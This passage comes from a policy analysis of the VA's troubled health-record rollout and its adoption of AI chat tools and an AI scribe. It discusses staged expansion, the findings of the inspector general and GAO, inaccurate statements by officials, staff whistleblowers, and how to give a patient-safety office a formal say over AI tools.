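1. **Put numbers on the next stage before starting the current one.** "Clear improvements" let VA decide afterward what was enough. A condition such as "no more than three serious errors in 3,000 signed notes, and no worse than typed notes" leaves less room.
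2. **Let the notes set the length of a stage.** At 670 notes a month each, two hospitals would need more than two months to produce 3,000. If managers want to go faster, they should start with more hospitals or accept a weaker test, and say which they have chosen.
3. **Wait for the next reader.** Many errors surface only when another clinician relies on the note, often at a follow-up visit. Three months between the early stages would catch some of these.
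4. **Vary the hospitals and spread them out.** Early stages should include a small rural clinic and a large city hospital, on both record systems. They should be far enough apart that a neighbor can take patients if one has to stop.
5. **Limit the number of sites in their first six months** to what the support team can handle without borrowing staff from the older ones. If three hospitals need help at once, the next group waits.
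6. **Repair the existing sites first.** A serious fault at any live hospital should hold the next stage until staff have fixed it there and checked whether the others have it.

Staged expansion is slower, and clinicians at the last hospitals will type their own notes for perhaps a year longer. If the early stages go well, the agency can make the later ones larger and closer together, but it should keep each stage small enough that every hospital in it could return to typed notes in the same week.

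## Outside checks on what agencies say about safety

Expanding in stages protects patients only if leaders report accurately what went wrong at the last stage. The people in charge of VA's record system gave Congress and inspectors several accounts that the department's own staff or data contradicted. VA OIG documented these in its July 2022 report on the unknown queue:

| When | What leaders said | What VA's staff or data showed |
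|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | The deputy secretary testified to Congress without mentioning patient harm | VHA told senior leaders about the harm in late 2021 |
| April 2022 | The program's executive director told Congress there was no evidence of harm | The same warning, several months old by then |
| June 2022 | The director told inspectors that work on the queue was complete and that it held 28 orders on average | The queue held 522 orders that morning |
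| July 2022 | The deputy secretary wrote that the queue had "potentially resulted in harm" | VHA's clinicians had already classed 149 events as harm |

The most serious statement came in April, when the director denied that "there's any evidence that it has harmed any patients, or that it will". VA switched Columbus to the system the same month. Deputy Secretary Donald Remy later argued that the queue was well known by December 2021 and that VA had procedures for handling it. His argument addresses how VA handled the backlog, but not why Congress heard nothing about the patients.

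### Who ran the numbers

The director gave the figure of 28 at a meeting about the OIG's draft report, and it may well have been right for Spokane alone. But the inspectors didn't have to argue about it, because they had run the queue report for every site themselves that morning.

The inspectors were in a weaker position when they had to ask the program for data. In July 2022, the OIG published a separate investigation into training results that program staff had given its inspectors. The staff had reported an 89 percent pass rate on users' proficiency checks, but an earlier version of the same analysis put it at 44 percent. The investigators did not find enough evidence that anyone meant to mislead them, but even an honest mistake of that size would have made the training look twice as successful as it was.

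An outside body should therefore be able to query the system directly. For an AI scribe, it would need read-only access to the drafts, the signed notes, the safety reports and the reviewers' raw scores, under the same privacy rules as the medical record. An agency can arrange this access before launch, when there are no safety problems to hide.

### What the watchdogs achieved

Staff and patients noticed the unknown queue, the wrong drug codes and the missed-appointment fault before auditors did. VHA's patient safety team had ranked the queue among its worst concerns 14 months before the OIG published its report, and Cerner had cleaned up the menu and added an alert by the time the report came out. The OIG contributed by making the harm public and keeping the issue open. VA had treated the work as finished, but the OIG judged that VA's action plans did not meet the intent of the recommendations.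 The OIG also told the Defense Department's inspector general about the problem, because the military uses the same product. Thirteen days after the report came out, Case testified about patient safety before a House subcommittee.

GAO's influence is easier to measure because it tracks each recommendation. GAO gave this count to the House in September 2026:

| GAO report | Subject | Recommendations | Fully implemented by August 2026 |
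|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Including hospital staff in decisions about how to set up the system | 1 | 0 |
| February 2021 | Closing serious test faults before go-live | 2 | 2 |
| February 2022 | Quality of transferred data, and users' reporting needs | 2 | 1 |
| May 2023 | Users' readiness, training and satisfaction, trouble tickets, independent assessment | 10 | 0 |
| March 2025 | Cost, schedule and performance targets | 3 | 1 |
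| **Total** | | **18** | **4** |

GAO had marked 12 of the 18 recommendations as priorities. In August, VA had partly implemented four of those and fully implemented none. According to GAO, the number of recommendations not fully implemented fell from 14 in August to 11 by 18 November. At least one of the three newly completed must have been a priority, because only two of the non-priority recommendations were still open in August. VA completed almost as many in those three months as in the previous six years. Two congressional hearings during those months may have helped, or GAO may have received evidence it was waiting for.

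VA may have acted on a recommendation that is still open, because GAO closes one only after seeing proof. GAO could not judge VA's work on transferred data, for example, while the rollout was paused. The total also gives equal weight to recommendations that differ in importance, such as using a register of stakeholders and closing every critical fault before go-live.

When VA acts on GAO's recommendations matters more than how many it eventually completes. GAO wanted VA to do three things before future go-lives: improve staff readiness scores, show progress toward its satisfaction targets, and set goals for the quality of transferred data. VA had brought eight hospitals live by the end of June 2026, and in August it had fully implemented none of the three. If VA completes them next year, staff at those hospitals will already have switched systems without them. VA also told Congress how fast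 it would expand without producing a complete master schedule, and in November GAO reported that it still lacked one covering all the required work.

The OIG counted 32 open recommendations in January 2026. It has also closed some as not implemented, so the list can shrink even when VA hasn't done the work.

An agency could make these lists more useful by publishing a signed answer to each open recommendation before every new stage. The agency would report whether the work is done, what proves it and, if it isn't done, who decided to go ahead anyway. Neither watchdog can stop a go-live, but an official who has to sign the answers may think harder before proceeding.

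### The reply that older findings are out of date

VA says it has since repaired the program its critics describe. VA staff had described disappearing notes, wrong doses and living patients marked as dead. A VA spokesperson responded by blaming mismanagement under the previous administration, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *VA staff cite Oracle Health EHR glitches as expansion nears*. When the rollout restarted in April 2026, officials said they had fixed hundreds of problems.

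VA has a point, since the queue, the drug codes and the missed appointments in Columbus date from 2020 to 2023, and outages have since become much rarer. Judging the software in Michigan by how it worked in Spokane six years ago would be unfair.

But some of the evidence is recent. On 1 July 2025, VA warned users of "massive degradation issues" after an emergency patch, according to The Spokesman-Review. On 29 August, it warned that for two days the system had not been recording information about upcoming appointments. Both alerts came less than a year before the Michigan go-lives, though they also show that VA told its users about faults promptly. GAO's findings about the schedule and the missing independent assessment describe the program as it stood in autumn 2026. Repairs to the software also don't address the findings about what leaders told Congress.

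The OIG counted the orders in the queue in one morning in 2022, and VA could settle much of this itself by publishing the same count for all 19 live sites. The independent assessment would be stronger evidence. Without it, people have only VA's word that the old findings no longer apply.

### Staff who speak up

Outside checks depend on employees who are willing to talk. More than two dozen current and former employees of the Spokane hospital told reporters that the system's flaws were exhausting staff and threatening veterans' safety, according to Stars and Stripes (2022). Most asked for anonymity because they feared reprisals. That year, regional leaders asked the hospital to cut positions as people left, partly because the new system had raised the hospital's payroll and reduced its revenue.

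In the most recent claim, a former Oracle employee alleges that the company laid her off because she had told supervisors that poor training and unfixed clinical faults were a danger to veterans. Oliverio reported the allegation on 18 November 2026, the day GAO testified to the Senate. Oracle's earlier public statements don't address her claims, which were not yet public. Verma told Congress in 2025 about better reliability, and said elsewhere that Oracle was proud to be finishing the project with VA.

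Her allegation about training is plausible, because VA's own secretary said in 2021 that training had not worked, and GAO was still waiting in August 2026 for VA to show that its improved training was effective. Her claim that Oracle laid her off for raising the issue needs different evidence. Companies lay people off for many reasons, and only Oracle's records and the timing of her warnings could show whether the warnings led to her layoff.

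VA can learn from that dispute without resolving it. An agency can require each supplier to keep a log of safety concerns that its employees raise, with the date, the response and the person responsible, and to share it every month. The agency would then still have a record of a warning after the person who gave it had left. The agency's safety office could also talk to a few of those employees without their managers present.

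### An early warning about the chat tools

The OIG used a faster method for VA's chat tools. It opened its review on 14 October 2025, lost more than three weeks to a government shutdown, and published a short memo on 15 January 2026 warning of a possible risk to patients. The final report came almost five months later. VA OIG (2024) had explained in an earlier memo that it publishes such memos when "immediate action by VA can help reduce further risk of harm". In the case of the unknown queue, more than 20 months passed between the technician's ticket and the OIG's report.

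In the memo, VA OIG reported that VHA had no formal way to identify, track or resolve risks from generative AI, and that the leaders who introduced the chat tools had not coordinated with the National Center for Patient Safety. VA OIG made no recommendations and sent VHA a draft only ten days before publication. Copies went to congressional committees, GAO and the White House budget office. Julie Kroviak, a physician who had accompanied Case to the 2022 House hearing on the record system, signed the memo.

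VA then gave the center a place on VHA's AI Assessment Subcommittee, according to TechTarget, and began work on an AI category for safety reports. The center had been asking to be involved for some time. It had met once with VHA's Digital Health Office about AI, but its efforts never led to a joint working group, Bureaucracy Times reports. VA might have made these changes anyway as its use of AI grew, but the memo is the most likely reason it acted when it did.

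So far, what has changed is mostly who attends the meetings. Clinicians could keep using the chat tools as before, and VA's guidance and reporting changes aren't due until April 2027. An early warning can get an office consulted within months, but the office still has to do the work that follows.

Publishing early also means relying on less evidence. The OIG's inspectors had finished their interviews for the memo by 10 December, with much of the review still ahead. That was enough here, because inspectors could easily establish whether anyone had consulted the safety center, and adding the center to a committee takes little effort. If a watchdog's early finding could lead a hospital to withdraw a useful tool, the watchdog should test more cases before publishing, or at least say how many it has checked.

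### Giving the safety office a formal say

VHA policy already made the center and the Office of Quality Management responsible for overseeing patient safety programs, but the center was not consulted about the chat tools. With the record system, the center's team reported its concerns about Spokane in 2021, and VHA told senior leaders about the harm late that year, but Walla Walla still went live in March 2022.

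A place on a subcommittee is an improvement, but its value depends on what the member can do after losing an argument. For high-impact AI, the safety office should be able to hold an expansion for a fixed time, such as ten working days, while staff investigate a specific concern. Only the accountable official should be able to overrule the hold, in writing, with a copy to the inspector general. The time limit keeps a cautious office from blocking a tool indefinitely. With the copy, an outside body learns about the disagreement when it happens instead of having to reconstruct it after a patient is hurt.

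### The case that oversight slows useful tools

VA's AI leaders put quick access to the chat tools ahead of safeguards, a choice that FedScoop linked to the administration's push to reduce oversight. Their concern about delay is reasonable. VA estimated that VA GPT saves each user 10 hours a month. If the scribe saves each of its 4,000 users the same amount, a six-month delay would deprive clinicians of 240,000 hours, or about what 120 people work in a year. Some of that time would have gone to patients waiting for appointments.

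Reviews can also be out of date by the time they are published. For example, Copilot Chat gained web search after the OIG's inspectors had looked at it. And answering auditors leaves staff less time to fix the problems the auditors found.

VA's history offers little evidence that outside checks cause the delays, though. VA brought 13 hospitals live in 2026 with most of GAO's recommendations unfinished, and the chat tools stayed in use throughout the OIG's review. Software faults caused the long pauses in the record system's rollout. The one possible exception is the 2022 delay in Boise, which followed the leak of the OIG's draft report, but the system's instability could also explain it.

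The objection is much stronger against requiring outside approval for every tool. The OIG took eight months to review two chatbots. At that speed, one team would need about 72 years to review VA's 215 high-impact uses. *VA watchdog uses AI to help compile healthcare facility audits* (Graham, 2026) reports that the OIG now uses Copilot Chat to review interview transcripts, questionnaire answers and other inspection data. That should save time, but a summary could leave out the one remark in which a nurse describes a missing order. Inspectors should read some of the transcripts in full and compare them with the summaries.

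It would be more practical for an outside team, not the agency, to choose a few tools each year and check the agency's results for them. For an AI scribe, the team could draw 100 signed notes at random and score them without seeing the hospital's figures, which would take about 17 hours at ten minutes a note. Suppose the hospital has reported that 4 percent of signed notes need correction. If that figure is right, the team would find eight or more such notes only about one time in 20, so finding that many would justify checking a larger sample before the tool goes to more hospitals.
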